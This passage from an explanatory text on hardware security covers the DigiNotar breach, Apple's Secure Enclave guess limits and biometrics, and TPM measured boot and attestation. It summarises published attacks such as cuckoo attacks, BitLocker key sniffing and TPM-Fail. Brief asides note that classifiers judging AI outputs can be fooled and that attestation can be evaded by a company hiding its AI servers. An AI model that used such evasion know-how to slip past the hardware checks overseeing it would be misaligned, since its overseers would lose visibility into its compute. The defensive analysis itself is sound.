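To issue a certificate, someone who controlled the servers also needed the signing key to be active in the module, and activating it took a smartcard and a PIN. But DigiNotar left some of the keys active all the time because its servers automatically signed regular lists of revoked certificates. It could not produce records of when staff had inserted or removed the cards. DigiNotar required two people to approve each certificate request, but they did so in a separate office system, and the certificate software then signed automatically. Someone who controlled that software could skip the approval.

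DigiNotar also ran a certificate authority for card payments in shops, and the intruder took over its server too. According to DigiNotar, however, the smartcard needed to use that authority's key had been in a vault throughout. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that the intruder could have used any key except this one to sign false certificates.

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine check that compared issued certificates with office records. They revoked the ones they found and thought they had contained the problem, but they had missed one covering Google's websites, which an attacker used for weeks to intercept traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95 per cent of them in Iran, though this is only a rough guide to the number of people affected. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency,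 ENISA, criticises the company for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. The public learned of the attack on 28 August, after a Gmail user received a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on Google's own certificates. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

### What each repair leaves open

The simplest fix is to remove commands, which leaves fewer combinations to check. This is how the safe devices in the Tookan tests resisted attack. But a device that can't export a key even in encrypted form can't back it up or move it to a replacement device. Removing commands also wouldn't have helped DigiNotar, because the intruder needed only the command to sign.

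Another repair is to prevent a key from having conflicting permissions. Clulow notes that a manufacturer can do this inside its own device, but an exported key carries no record of its permissions, so someone could import it twice with a different role each time. He thought only a change to the standard's format for exported keys would fix this, and that the change would somewhat reduce compatibility. Bortolozzo and colleagues later found a secure configuration that needed no new cryptography. Centenaro and Focardi, in *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification*, prefer to leave the roles unrestricted and vary the key itself. None of these measures affects what a key does within its proper role, so a key reserved for signing will still sign a false certificate.

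Formal verification uses a mathematical search or proof, rather than the designer's intuition, to check every sequence of commands. Künnemann used it to prove that keys stay secret in one configuration of PKCS #11. Such a proof covers only the stated property. Even a perfect proof of key secrecy would not have ruled out the PIN attack, because the key stayed secret throughout. The proof also applies to a model of the product, and the product may differ from that model. secgroup's *APDU-level attacks on crypto tokens* reports that three products performed some encryption with sensitive keys in software on the attached computer, outside the device that was supposed to confine the keys.

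Rate limits help when misuse takes many operations. Bond and Anderson found that the Visa module would generate keys without limit, and that generating 65,536 of them made it 65,536 times easier to find one by searching. A cap would have prevented this. But setting a cap requires a good estimate of how many operations an attack needs. If a module allowed 100 PIN checks per account per day, guessing one by one would take about 50 days on average, while the improved attack would finish on the first day. For certificates, even a cap of one a day would be too high, since a single false certificate exposed most of DigiNotar's victims.

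Human approval can stop a single bad signature if the module itself requires it. DigiNotar's two approvers could be bypassed because the module would sign without them. A card that staff insert for each session and then remove is harder to bypass, but the people holding the cards still have to know what they are approving. Bond and Anderson preferred the older Visa module in this respect because staff managed its most important keys at a terminal attached directly to it, whereas the 4758's operators depended on what its host PC displayed. Approval is also slow, so it suits a key that signs four times a year, but no bank could have an employee approve every cash withdrawal.

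Public logs are meant to expose misuse quickly after it happens. DigiNotar's own records could not do this, because the intruder could edit them and they omitted the serial numbers needed to revoke certificates. The principle of Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs that browsers now rely on, is that certificate authorities must publish every certificate in a log they cannot alter. Google can then search the log for certificates in its own name instead of waiting for a user in Iran to report a warning. The log does not prevent the first interception, and somebody has to watch it. It also works only for things that are safe to publish, such as certificates, so it would not work for PIN checks.

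## How does the Secure Enclave limit guesses and judge a fingerprint or face?

A hardware security module accepts commands from any caller with the right credentials, which is how the intruder at DigiNotar could use keys that never left the module. The Secure Enclave also guards keys, but before releasing them it has to check whether the person holding the phone is the owner. A passcode is easy to check because it is either right or wrong. No two scans of the same finger or face are identical, so the device can only estimate whether a scan matches closely enough. Apple's design therefore uses an exact rule for passcodes and a statistical one for fingerprints and faces, and the two rules fail in different ways.

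### A computer inside the chip

*Apple Platform Security* (Apple, 2026) describes the current design. The Secure Enclave shares a chip with the phone's main processor but has its own processor core, operating system and Boot ROM. No other software runs on that core, so a malicious app can't use it to learn the Secure Enclave's secrets from small changes in timing. The core also runs at a fairly low clock speed, which helps protect it against attacks on its clock and power supply.

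When the phone starts, the main processor hands over a copy of the Secure Enclave's operating system. The Secure Enclave's Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on this copy and, if the signature is wrong, blocks all use of the Secure Enclave until the next reset. In chips from the A13 onwards (first used in the iPhone 11), a separate circuit also hashes the software as it loads, and the Secure Enclave mixes the hash into some of its keys. Altered software would produce different keys, so it could not unlock data protected with the original keys. This is a form of sealing, and Apple intends it to work even if somebody finds a flaw in the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM.

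The Secure Enclave keeps its working data in a reserved part of the phone's ordinary memory. An attacker might try to read or change that data, so the Secure Enclave encrypts everything it writes there with a random key that it generates at each start, and attaches a tag that reveals any alteration. Since the A11 chip, it has also given each block of memory a number that changes with every write, so that an attacker can't put back an older block with its once-valid tag. If a check fails, the Secure Enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

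The Secure Enclave also holds the phone's unique key, which software can use but not read. Since the A9 chip, the Secure Enclave has generated this key during manufacture and written it permanently into the silicon, so neither Apple nor its suppliers ever has a copy. An attacker would have to physically extract the key from the chip. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) found no public evidence that this was economically feasible.

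The Secure Enclave has no permanent storage, so the count of wrong passcodes has to be stored elsewhere. In chips from the A8 to the A11, the count was in a simple memory chip wired only to the Secure Enclave, with no security features of its own. The first more capable storage chip came with the A12, but only the version from autumn 2020 enforces the limit on guesses itself.

### One passcode attempt

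When the owner chooses a passcode, the Secure Enclave combines it with the phone's unique key and sends the result to the storage chip, along with the maximum number of attempts. The storage chip adds a random number and its own unique key, then calculates two values from the mixture. It keeps one, the verifier, to check later guesses. It sends the other to the Secure Enclave without keeping a copy. The Secure Enclave needs this second value to unlock the owner's data.

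1. Someone types a code on the screen, and the main processor passes it to the Secure Enclave.
2. The Secure Enclave combines the code with the phone's unique key in a deliberately repetitive calculation that takes about 80 milliseconds.
3. It sends the result to the storage chip, which adds one to the count. If the count now exceeds the maximum, the chip erases its record, including the random number, and nobody can ever calculate the missing value again.
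4. Otherwise, the chip repeats its original calculation. If the new verifier matches the stored one, it sends the second value to the Secure Enclave and resets the count to zero.
5. The Secure Enclave uses that value to unlock the keys to the owner's files.

The order of counting and checking matters because an attacker may control the power supply. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* describes early attacks on phones without a Secure Enclave, in which the attacker cut the power after a wrong guess but before the phone had recorded it. If the phone counts each guess before checking it, cutting the power after a wrong guess doesn't restore the attempt.

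The main processor receives the result of the code check. It also handles the code itself, because it controls the screen, so malicious software that has taken over the operating system could record the code as the owner types it. But the main processor never receives a lasting key in unencrypted form. *iOS Platform Security* (Draschbacher, 2026), a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, describes what happens when an app opens a file. Each file has its own key, which the phone stores in encrypted form. The operating system sends this encrypted key to the Secure Enclave, which decrypts it and encrypts it again under a temporary key shared with the encryption engine beside the flash storage. The operating system passes the re-encrypted key to the engine and gets back the contents of the file. A copy of the re-encrypted key is useless after a restart, because the temporary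 key changes.

Once the phone is unlocked, an attacker who controls the operating system can get files by requesting them. Locking the phone doesn't end all of this access, because by default third-party apps' files become available when the owner first enters the passcode after a restart and stay available when the screen locks. According to *Data Security on Mobile Devices*, police are likely to seize most phones in this state, and forensic tools exploit it. These tools can copy the files without getting past the guess limit.

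### What ten guesses are worth

If the owner picked a six-digit code at random, a limit of ten guesses gives an attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. Without the limit, the attacker could try every possible code in about 22 hours.

Few owners choose a code at random. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) asked 1,220 people to choose a code on their own smartphones as if to unlock them, then simulated an attacker who tries the most popular codes first. Ten guesses found 6.5 per cent of the six-digit codes, 6,500 times the attacker's chance against random codes. The same number of guesses found 4.6 per cent of the four-digit codes, and the difference was not statistically significant. People choosing four digits often use dates, but there are fewer natural six-digit choices, and many people use 123456 or a repeated digit. The participants were mostly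 young Americans choosing a code for a study, so the exact percentages may not apply to everyone. Still, the gap between chosen and random codes is so large that the owner's choice of code clearly matters far more than its length.

Apple warns people who choose one of 2,910 common six-digit codes but lets them keep the code. Markert and colleagues found that lists of this size have little or no benefit against an attacker who gets few guesses. When they banned 2,740 of the 10,000 four-digit codes, ten guesses matched none of the 127 codes that participants chose, but participants found the process frustrating. They suggest banning about a tenth of all codes as a compromise.

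Apple also makes people wait between guesses. The delay is one minute after the fourth wrong code and rises in steps to eight hours after the ninth. The delays add up to 12 hours and 21 minutes before the tenth guess, compared with 1 hour and 36 minutes in the versions of iOS that Markert and colleagues examined. Restarting the phone also restarts the current delay.

The delays don't reduce the number of guesses a patient thief gets. They probably protect mainly the owner, since a child playing with the phone could otherwise use up all ten attempts in about a minute. For the same reason, the same wrong code entered several times in a row counts as one mistake. A stricter limit always makes it easier to lock out the owner, just as a more sensitive tamper response makes an HSM more likely to erase its keys by accident.

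### From a fingerprint to a key

On an iPhone, a fingerprint scan travels from the sensor to the Secure Enclave through the main processor. Apple's *Biometric security* explains that the processor forwards the scan but can't read it. The factory gives each sensor and its Secure Enclave a shared secret, which they use to agree on a new encryption key for each session. The Secure Enclave turns the scan into a map of the ridge angles, compares it with the stored map and discards the image. An app that requests the check receives only a pass or fail result.

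Face ID's camera projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face and measures its depth. The camera signs its images and sends them to the Secure Enclave, where a neural network converts them into numbers to compare with the enrolled face. Other neural networks check that the person is looking at the phone and search for signs of a photograph or mask. The camera also randomizes the order of its images and projects a pattern specific to the device, to make prepared recordings harder to use.

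These networks need more computing power than a passcode check. In chips from the A11 to the A13, Apple built the hardware for them into the Secure Enclave. Since the A14, the Secure Enclave has shared the main processor's neural network hardware. A separate controller clears that hardware each time it switches between the main processor's tasks and the Secure Enclave's, and the Secure Enclave's data has its own encryption key and memory range. Sharing avoids duplicating a large circuit, but the isolation of the face check now depends on the switch working correctly.

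A fingerprint or face match only recovers a key that was already derived from the passcode. Draschbacher explains that when the owner enters the passcode, one program in the Secure Enclave derives the master key to the owner's files. The program encrypts this key with a random secret, gives the secret to a second program that handles biometrics, and deletes the unencrypted key. If a finger or face later matches, the second program returns the secret, and the first can decrypt the master key.

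This is why a phone requires the passcode after a restart. The random secret is gone, and even a perfect fingerprint match can't replace it. The Secure Enclave also discards what it needs for biometric unlocking after five failed matches, after 48 hours without an unlock, or when it receives a remote command to lock.

It also makes biometrics a weaker check than the passcode against someone who takes over the Secure Enclave's software. An attacker who altered the passcode check to accept any code would still lack the correct code, which is needed to derive the key. But while biometric unlocking is available, the Secure Enclave already holds everything needed to recover the master key, protected only by the software that checks for a match.

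### When the link to the sensor is weak

Windows Hello, Microsoft's system for logging in with a fingerprint or face, shows why the data going into and out of the component that checks a fingerprint or face needs as much protection as the component itself. In 2023 Microsoft asked the security company Blackwing Intelligence to test the fingerprint sensors in three laptops, made by Dell, Lenovo and Microsoft. Each sensor had its own chip that compared fingerprints and reported the result to Windows. With physical access to the laptops, the researchers got past the login on all three. They didn't need to imitate the owner's fingerprint, because they could make Windows accept a result that didn't depend on it.

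Microsoft had already designed a protocol that lets Windows confirm it is talking to a genuine sensor, but two of the three machines did not use it. Blackwing mainly advised manufacturers to turn it on. The third machine did use it, but Blackwing still got past its fingerprint check because the protocol did not cover everything the sensor relied on.

In 2025 Tillmann Osswald and Baptiste David, researchers at the German security company ERNW, attacked the stored templates instead. They showed that someone with administrator rights on a PC could tamper with the database of enrolled faces and fingerprints so that Windows accepted the wrong person. The comparison worked correctly, but it compared the attacker's face with the attacker's own template. Microsoft's Enhanced Sign-in Security prevents this by moving the templates and the matching into an isolated part of the machine, but many PCs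 lack the hardware it requires.

Apple avoids both weaknesses by designing the sensor, templates and matching system together, which is easier for a company that builds the whole device. Its separate keyboard with a fingerprint sensor is closer to the Windows case. The keyboard stores no templates, and the Mac's Secure Enclave does the matching. A circuit in the keyboard proves to the Mac that Apple made the keyboard.

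### How often is the judgement wrong?

Apple states that the chance of a random person unlocking someone else's phone is less than 1 in 50,000 with Touch ID, its fingerprint system, and less than 1 in 1 million with Face ID. The chance rises with each additional finger or appearance the owner enrols, because a stranger then needs to match only one of several templates. After five failed attempts, the phone requires the passcode.

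If each attempt comes from a different random person, the total risk of a false match is roughly the risk per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts.

| Method | Chance per attempt | Attempts | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random four-digit code | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Random six-digit code | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touch ID, one finger enrolled | Under 1 in 50,000 | 5 | Under 1 in 10,000 |
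| Touch ID, five fingers enrolled | Up to 1 in 10,000 | 5 | Up to 1 in 2,000 |
| Face ID, one appearance | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | Under 1 in 200,000 |
| Face ID, two appearances | Up to 1 in 500,000 | 5 | Up to 1 in 100,000 |

The cap on failed attempts makes fingerprint and face matching usable even though it can accept the wrong person. Without the cap, about 35,000 strangers trying one after another would together have an even chance of unlocking a phone that has one enrolled finger. The cap does not protect against someone who happens to match on the first try. In a city of eight million people, as many as eight could open a given phone this way with Face ID, although a thief would have no easy way to find them.

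In Face ID, hardware acts on the output of a neural network. If the network wrongly accepts a face, the hardware still releases the keys. Apple's figure for how often this happens applies under particular conditions, most importantly that the other person is chosen at random. The rate is higher for twins, siblings who look like the owner, and children under 13, whose features may not have fully developed. A mask over the nose and mouth raises it further in these cases. Apple advises anyone worried about a false match to use a passcode instead.

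The figure of 1 in 1 million applies to random people, so it also does not measure the chance that a thief succeeds with a model of the owner's head. That chance depends on the network that detects fakes and on the attacker's effort. Similarly, if a chip relied on a classifier to judge an AI model's outputs, the classifier's error rate on ordinary outputs would be a poor guide to how often a determined opponent could fool it.

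The stored template also changes over time. If Face ID narrowly fails to recognise someone who then immediately enters the correct passcode, it captures the face again and may add the result to the enrolled data. This helps it recognise an owner who has grown a beard, but it could also lead it to accept a similar-looking sibling who knows the passcode, since the phone has no other way to tell which of them typed it. Apple limits the effect by discarding the new data after a finite number of matches, or if the person stops matching it.

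### A button that software cannot press

A match shows that the owner is present, but not that they intend to approve a particular action. Malicious software could start a payment while the owner is looking at the screen, so Apple connects a physical button directly to the Secure Enclave, a feature it calls secure intent. To pay in a shop with Face ID, the owner double-clicks the side button before the face check. The button's signal doesn't pass through the operating system, so even software with full control of the phone can't fake it. With Touch ID, putting a finger on the sensor serves the same purpose.

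For payments in apps and on websites, the confirmation expires if the payment isn't complete within 60 seconds. Secure intent also protects the pairing of a fingerprint keyboard with a Mac, because a false pairing would let an attacker supply the scans.

The button proves that somebody pressed it, but the operating system controls the screen that shows the request. An owner can therefore still be tricked into approving the wrong thing, as the operators of the IBM 4758 could.

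An even simpler physical rule protects the microphone in Apple's laptops. When a sensor detects that the lid is closed, a fixed circuit disconnects the microphone within half a second. On recent models, no software is involved, not even firmware, so there is nothing to reprogram. The rule is reliable because it depends on a single fact that a sensor can measure directly, whereas no comparable circuit could decide whether a face belongs to the owner.

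### How the guess limit has failed

*The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring* (Skorobogatov, 2016) describes an attack on the iPhone 5c's count of passcode attempts, using parts that cost less than $100. Skorobogatov estimated that a refined version would need about three months for a six-digit code. Among other defences, he recommended that phones authenticate their memory chips so that nobody could substitute old contents. Apple's later storage chips do this, but there is no evidence that his work prompted the change. Apple had already introduced the Secure Enclave three years before his demonstration.

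The guess limit has probably failed on phones with a Secure Enclave too. In 2018 the American company Grayshift began selling police a device called GrayKey that could work out iPhone passcodes. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* describes a leaked image of it guessing the six-digit code of an iPhone X, with an estimated time of about two days and four hours. That August, Grayshift reportedly unlocked an iPhone X for the Seattle police in just over two weeks. A limit of ten guesses should have prevented both. The study infers that GrayKey exploited a flaw in the Secure Enclave, but calls this speculation because neither the flaw nor any repair is public.

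In the iPhone X, the Secure Enclave enforced the limit on guesses, and the memory chip beside it only stored the count. If the newer storage chips work as Apple describes, an attacker who takes over the Secure Enclave still gets only ten guesses unless they also defeat the storage chip.

In September 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, an attack that exploits a flaw in the main processor's Boot ROM on every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix the flaw with an update, and it affected hundreds of millions of devices, according to MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak on iPhone 4S Through iPhone X* (2019). Schneier points out in *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* that an attacker needs the phone in hand and has to repeat the attack every time the phone starts.

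Checkm8 takes over the main processor but not the Secure Enclave. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) notes that Apple designed the Secure Enclave with this kind of flaw in mind, so on phones that have one, the attacker still needs another way past the passcode. Apple corrected the Boot ROM in new models, beginning with the iPhone XS and XR, and added a defence for some older phones in iOS 14. On those phones, the Secure Enclave crashes the phone if it receives a request to decrypt the owner's data after the phone has started in the recovery mode that checkm8 uses.

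That defence did not last on every model. The developers of a checkm8-based tool reported on their website, checkra.in, that they could disable it on phones with an A10 chip by using another flaw, blackbird, to take control of the Secure Enclave. The iPhone Wiki's *Blackbird Exploit* places this flaw in the Secure Enclave's own Boot ROM, in the A8, A9, A10 and T2 chips. Both roots of trust in these devices therefore contain errors that Apple can't remove. From the A12 onwards, the Secure Enclave's Boot ROM blocks access to passcode-protected data when the phone starts in this recovery mode, so the protection no longer depends on software that loads later.

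The newer A12 and A13 chips, which Apple used in the iPhone XS and iPhone 11 series, also have a permanent flaw. In June 2026 the security company Paradigm Shift published an attack on their Boot ROM. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the attack does not directly affect the Secure Enclave but gives attackers more ways to approach it. The A14 and later chips are safe from this attack because they configure a memory protection feature correctly.

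Owners of the affected phones can replace them or choose a stronger passcode. Even if every limit on guesses fails, each guess still requires the 80-millisecond calculation on the phone, so trying every six-character passcode of lowercase letters and digits would take more than five and a half years. As with six-digit codes, owners get the full benefit only if they choose the characters at random.

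## How does a TPM record what a computer booted, and what does its report prove?

Apple can refuse to load unapproved software on an iPhone because it writes the operating system and designs the chip that checks it. But a PC's firmware, boot loader and operating system may come from three different companies. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the main TPM standard, notes that a PC's maker therefore often can't know who signed all the code that will run on it. With a TPM, the maker doesn't need to know, because the computer records what it ran and other people judge the record.

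This limited role made the TPM cheap enough for ordinary computers. Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* explains that the TPM's designers saved money partly by protecting the chip only against software attacks, whereas the IBM 4758 also resisted physical tampering.

### A register that software can only add to

A TPM has 24 platform configuration registers (PCRs), each of which holds one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only send a measurement, and the TPM then extends the register by hashing the old value together with the measurement:

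new value = H(old value || measurement)

The two bars mean that the TPM joins the values end to end before hashing them. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) describes how the record builds up. The first code to run measures itself. After that, each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage, extends a register with the result and only then hands over control. Each stage also adds an entry to an event log, a list of everything measured, which is kept in the computer's ordinary memory.

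By convention, registers 0 to 7 cover the firmware and early start-up, and registers 8 to 15 are for the operating system. *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide from the open-source firmware project TianoCore, assigns register 0 to the main firmware code, register 4 to the program that starts the operating system, and register 7 to the secure boot settings.

A toy hash shows how extending works. Suppose every value has two digits. To hash, the TPM writes the old value followed by the measurement as a four-digit number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register starts at 00. The measurements are 46 for the firmware, 17 for the boot loader and 75 for the kernel, the core of the operating system. An altered boot loader has the measurement 62.

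| | Normal boot | Altered boot loader | Boot loader and kernel in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First extend | 0046 → 46 | 0046 → 46 | 0046 → 46 |
| Second extend | 4617 → 58 | 4662 → 06 | 4675 → 19 |
| Third extend | 5875 → 55 | 0675 → 93 | 1917 → 74 |

Changing the boot loader changes the final value even though the kernel is the same, and so does changing the order of the measurements. An altered boot loader can't conceal the change because the firmware recorded it before running it. When the boot loader takes control, the register already holds 06, and the TPM has no command to set it to 58.

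The altered boot loader can still send false measurements of everything that loads after it, because it now sends the measurements. To hide its own alteration, it would need a measurement that turns 06 into 55. This is easy with the toy hash: 37 works, because 0637 leaves a remainder of 55. With SHA-256, no known method is much better than trying one input after another, and the number of possible results has 78 digits. The register should return to its starting value only when the whole computer restarts, and then the firmware measures the boot loader again.

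All of this assumes that the first code to run measures the software correctly. If it sends a false measurement, the TPM stores it. *BootKeeper* (2019) reproduced several attacks in which altered firmware forged its own measurements or left part of its code unmeasured. This first code is therefore a root of trust, and because it runs on the computer's main processor, the record's reliability depends on code outside the TPM.

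### Recording and refusing

PCs also have secure boot, which resembles Apple's. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes how it halts the start-up if a signature check fails. A PC can use secure boot together with measured boot, which records in register 7 whether secure boot is on and which certificate approved the boot loader. Someone who switches secure boot off can start any software they like, but register 7 will show that it is off.

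Secure boot applies one set of rules for everyone, set by whoever controls the list of accepted keys. With measured boot, a bank and an employer can apply different rules to the same laptop. They can also change their rules without changing anything on the laptop, for example after a researcher finds a flaw in a software version they used to accept.

### From the register to a signed report

A signed report of the registers is called a quote, and two key pairs support it. The endorsement key identifies the TPM. The TPM's maker usually installs it at the factory and signs a certificate for its public half. But the TPM can't use this key to sign quotes, as *Peacock* (2026) explains, so it generates a separate attestation key. The party requesting the report, known as the verifier, has to confirm that both keys belong to the same TPM. A typical exchange goes like this:

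1. The computer sends the endorsement certificate and the public half of the attestation key. The verifier checks that a TPM maker it trusts signed the certificate.
2. The verifier encrypts a secret for the endorsement key and names the attestation key in the same message. The TPM reveals the secret only if it holds both keys, so a correct answer links them. The verifier can store this link and skip the first two steps next time.
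3. The verifier sends a fresh random number and a list of the registers it wants to see.
4. The TPM signs the random number and the register values with the attestation key. This is the quote.
5. The computer returns the quote together with the event log.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It recalculates the registers from the log and compares each log entry with its reference values, the measurements of software it accepts.

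The event log doesn't need its own signature. In the toy example, a computer with the altered boot loader could send a false log that reads 46, 17, 75. The verifier would calculate 55 from it, which doesn't match the 93 that the TPM signed. A true log would produce 93 but would also reveal the 62.

The log also shortens the list of reference values the verifier needs. If a computer has five components and the verifier accepts four versions of each, it can check the log entries against 20 reference values instead of checking the register's final value against 1,024.

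A company can run this exchange at regular intervals or whenever a computer tries to join its network, according to *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, a guide from the open-source project tpm2-software.

### A disk key that depends on the record

Sealing uses the same registers but needs no remote verifier. The most familiar example is BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. By default, BitLocker stores the disk's key on the disk itself, encrypted so that only this computer's TPM can release it, and only while registers 7 and 11 hold the expected values (Werling, Zahin and Seifert, *Not Discrete Enough*, 2025).

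Register 11 is still empty when Windows starts to load. Once Windows has the key, it extends the register, so software that runs later can't get the key from the TPM until the computer restarts. This resembles the one-way locks in the IBM 4758.

The owner sees only the login screen. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, the key stays locked because that computer has a different TPM. If the thief instead starts the laptop from a USB stick containing Linux, a different certificate approves the boot loader, so register 7 gets a different value and the key stays locked.

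BitLocker seals the key to register 7, which records who approved the boot loader, so updating the boot loader doesn't lock owners out of their disks. Sealing the key to the boot loader's exact hash would lock them out after every update unless Windows sealed the key again first. With register 7, however, the TPM will also release the key to any other boot loader approved under the same certificate, including an old version with a known flaw.

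### What a quote proves

If the TPM is working properly and its key is still secret, a valid quote proves that this TPM held these values after the verifier chose its random number. If the log entries match the reference values, the TPM also received the measurements of software that the verifier accepts. This does not prove that the computer is safe, because several gaps remain.

Since a measurement identifies software without judging it, a program on the reference list may have a flaw that nobody has found yet.

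The measurements also describe the software only as it was when it loaded. If an attacker breaks into the running system an hour later and changes a program in memory, no register changes, and a new quote would show the original values with a valid signature. The random number guarantees only that the signature is recent.

The quote also doesn't prove that the record is complete. Lacko and Švenda built a tool that sits between a virtual computer and a software version of a TPM and captures every command that passes between them. The tool can detect a log that omits or alters a measurement. But if the computer never measured a component, there is no command to capture, and the quote and the log still agree.

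### The right answer from the wrong computer

Even a truthful quote may come from a different computer. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a distinction between verifying that a genuine TPM with acceptable software exists and verifying that this TPM is in the device being checked. Ordinary attestation verifies only the first.

In 2008, Parno described what he called a cuckoo attack. Malware on a laptop forwards the verifier's messages to a second computer, which belongs to the attacker and runs approved software. The second computer's TPM sends an accurate report of its own software, and the verifier mistakes it for the laptop's report and trusts the infected laptop. The endorsement certificate doesn't prevent this, because it proves only that the key belongs to some TPM.

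The verifier cannot prevent this attack by insisting on a fast answer. The TPMs of the time took half a second or more to sign, and in half a second a signal at the speed of light could circle the earth about four times, so the malware had time to consult a distant machine. Disconnecting the laptop from the network does not reliably prevent the attack either, because an attacker who owns the second TPM may be able to extract its private key and give it to the malware in advance. The malware can then imitate that TPM without a connection.

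The defences that work in principle let the verifier confirm that it is dealing with one particular TPM. One is a special socket wired directly to the chip. An ordinary USB port isn't enough, because software on the computer controls how outside devices reach the TPM. Parno thought a new socket would require too much cooperation among manufacturers to arrive soon. Another defence is for the verifier to know the TPM's key beforehand. The manufacturer could print a code for the key on the case, although on a public computer someone could stick a different code over it. Eleven years later, *simTPM* (2019) still named a direct wire and advance knowledge of the key as the preferred solutions.

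A company can record the key of each laptop's TPM when the laptop arrives. The TPM standard also provides for a platform certificate, in which the computer's maker states which TPM it installed. Both methods stop malware from substituting another TPM. They are much weaker against someone who can open the case, because the certificate describes the computer as it left the factory. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Platform Firmware Profile* gives solder as an example of what binds a TPM to its computer, but some TPMs are small modules that plug into the motherboard, and an owner can move one to another machine. This weakness is minor for an employer looking for malware on its own laptops, but serious when the suspect is the owner, such as a company hiding the use of its AI servers.

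### What attackers have taken from TPMs

A separate TPM chip has to send the disk key to the main processor, and in many computers it does so unencrypted over exposed wiring. Hackaday's *Beating Bitlocker in 43 Seconds* (2024) reports that a researcher known as stacksmashing removed the back cover of an older Lenovo ThinkPad and read the key, which decrypts the whole disk, from an unused connector. The attack used a Raspberry Pi Pico costing less than $10, according to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*. Microsoft recommends making the user enter a PIN before the TPM releases the key, according to *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023). TPM 2.0 can also encrypt its traffic.

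Encrypting traffic doesn't stop the attack that Werling and colleagues demonstrated. The Trusted Computing Group requires a computer to reset its TPM and its processor together, because otherwise someone could clear the TPM's registers and fill them with the measurements of a normal start-up. Werling and colleagues did this on a laptop and a desktop computer, both running Windows 11 with default settings. They needed less than ten minutes with each machine and at most $5 worth of parts, and they could then read and change everything on the disk. Bernhard Kauer found the same weakness in an early TPM in July 2004.

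Both machines used the same model of TPM, and other designs may be harder to attack, but the weakness seems to come from the arrangement as a whole. The measurements of a normal start-up are not secret and can't easily be made secret, because verifiers need to see them. Werling and colleagues recommend a PIN or password, which an attacker can't reconstruct from the event log. A firmware password that prevents the computer from starting from a USB stick adds little protection, because someone with the machine can often clear it.

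For new computers, they recommend putting the TPM inside the main processor or its supporting chips, where no wires are exposed. But Jacob and colleagues broke into the security processor that runs AMD's built-in TPM by disturbing its voltage, and in that case a PIN did not protect the disk. Werling and Seifert worked on both studies and still consider a built-in TPM safer because it gives an attacker fewer ways in.

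An attack called TPM-Fail needed no access to the wiring. A common type of digital signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, that satisfy

*s* × *k* = *h* + *r* × *d*

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key and *k* is a random number that the TPM chooses for each signature and keeps secret. (All arithmetic is modulo a large known number.) Everything except *k* and *d* is public, so anyone who learned *k* for one signature could calculate the private key.

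Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2019), in *TPM-FAIL*, found that some TPMs signed slightly faster when *k* began with a run of zeros. One fast signature reveals very little, but each adds an equation with the same unknown *d*, and enough equations together determine *d*. Working on the computer itself, the team recovered a key from Intel's built-in TPM after about 1,300 signatures, in less than two minutes. Recovering a key from a separate STMicroelectronics chip took fewer than 40,000 signatures. They also stole the key of a server that authenticated remote connections by timing 45,000 connection attempts from another machine on the same local network. A thief who copied an attestation key this way could sign quotes for software that the computer never ran.

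Intel released a fix in November 2019, nine months after the team reported the flaw. STMicroelectronics supplied a corrected version, which the team tested successfully that September. The original STMicroelectronics chip had passed an official security evaluation that explicitly required resistance to timing attacks.

### Keeping the lists up to date

The cryptographic checks in attestation stay the same from year to year, but a company has to change the reference values whenever the software changes. If it installs an update before adding the new measurements to its list of reference values, every healthy computer fails the check.

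Ideally, each software maker publishes a signed list of measurements, called a reference integrity manifest. TianoCore's *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (2021) describes how a verifier compares the event log with this list. The standards are still being developed, and in 2026 the Trusted Computing Group released both a format for manifests of individual components and part of a general attestation framework for public review.

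Where no list exists, tpm2-software suggests measuring one computer and using the results as the reference for others with the same hardware and software. This is practical in a data centre with thousands of identical machines. But if the first computer is already infected, others with the same malware will be judged healthy.

Lacko and Švenda show how much the measurements can change even without an attacker. They studied releases from 2020 to 2025 of systemd, the software that starts the other services on most major versions of Linux, and started a test computer 1,000 times with each release. A part of systemd had measured the kernel's start-up settings since 2016, but the documentation did not mention this until 2021. In 2022 the developers moved the measurement from register 8 to register 12. Some newer measurements appear only in separate log files, so a verifier that requests just the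 standard log can't explain the values in the quote.

Lacko and Švenda's results mostly agreed with the documentation, but systemd is unusually well documented. They could interpret much less of what Windows 11 measured, and they did not try to interpret the firmware's measurements because manufacturers rarely explain them. A verifier that treated every unfamiliar value as an attack would probably raise far more false alarms than real ones.

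The verifier can use a shorter list if it accepts anything signed by certain companies. But reputable companies sometimes sign software with serious flaws, and the signature remains valid after they discover the problem. An attacker can then install the old version, which secure boot accepts because the signature is genuine, and exploit the flaw once it runs. A disk key that depends only on the signer doesn't protect against this attack, because the old and repaired versions have the same signer.

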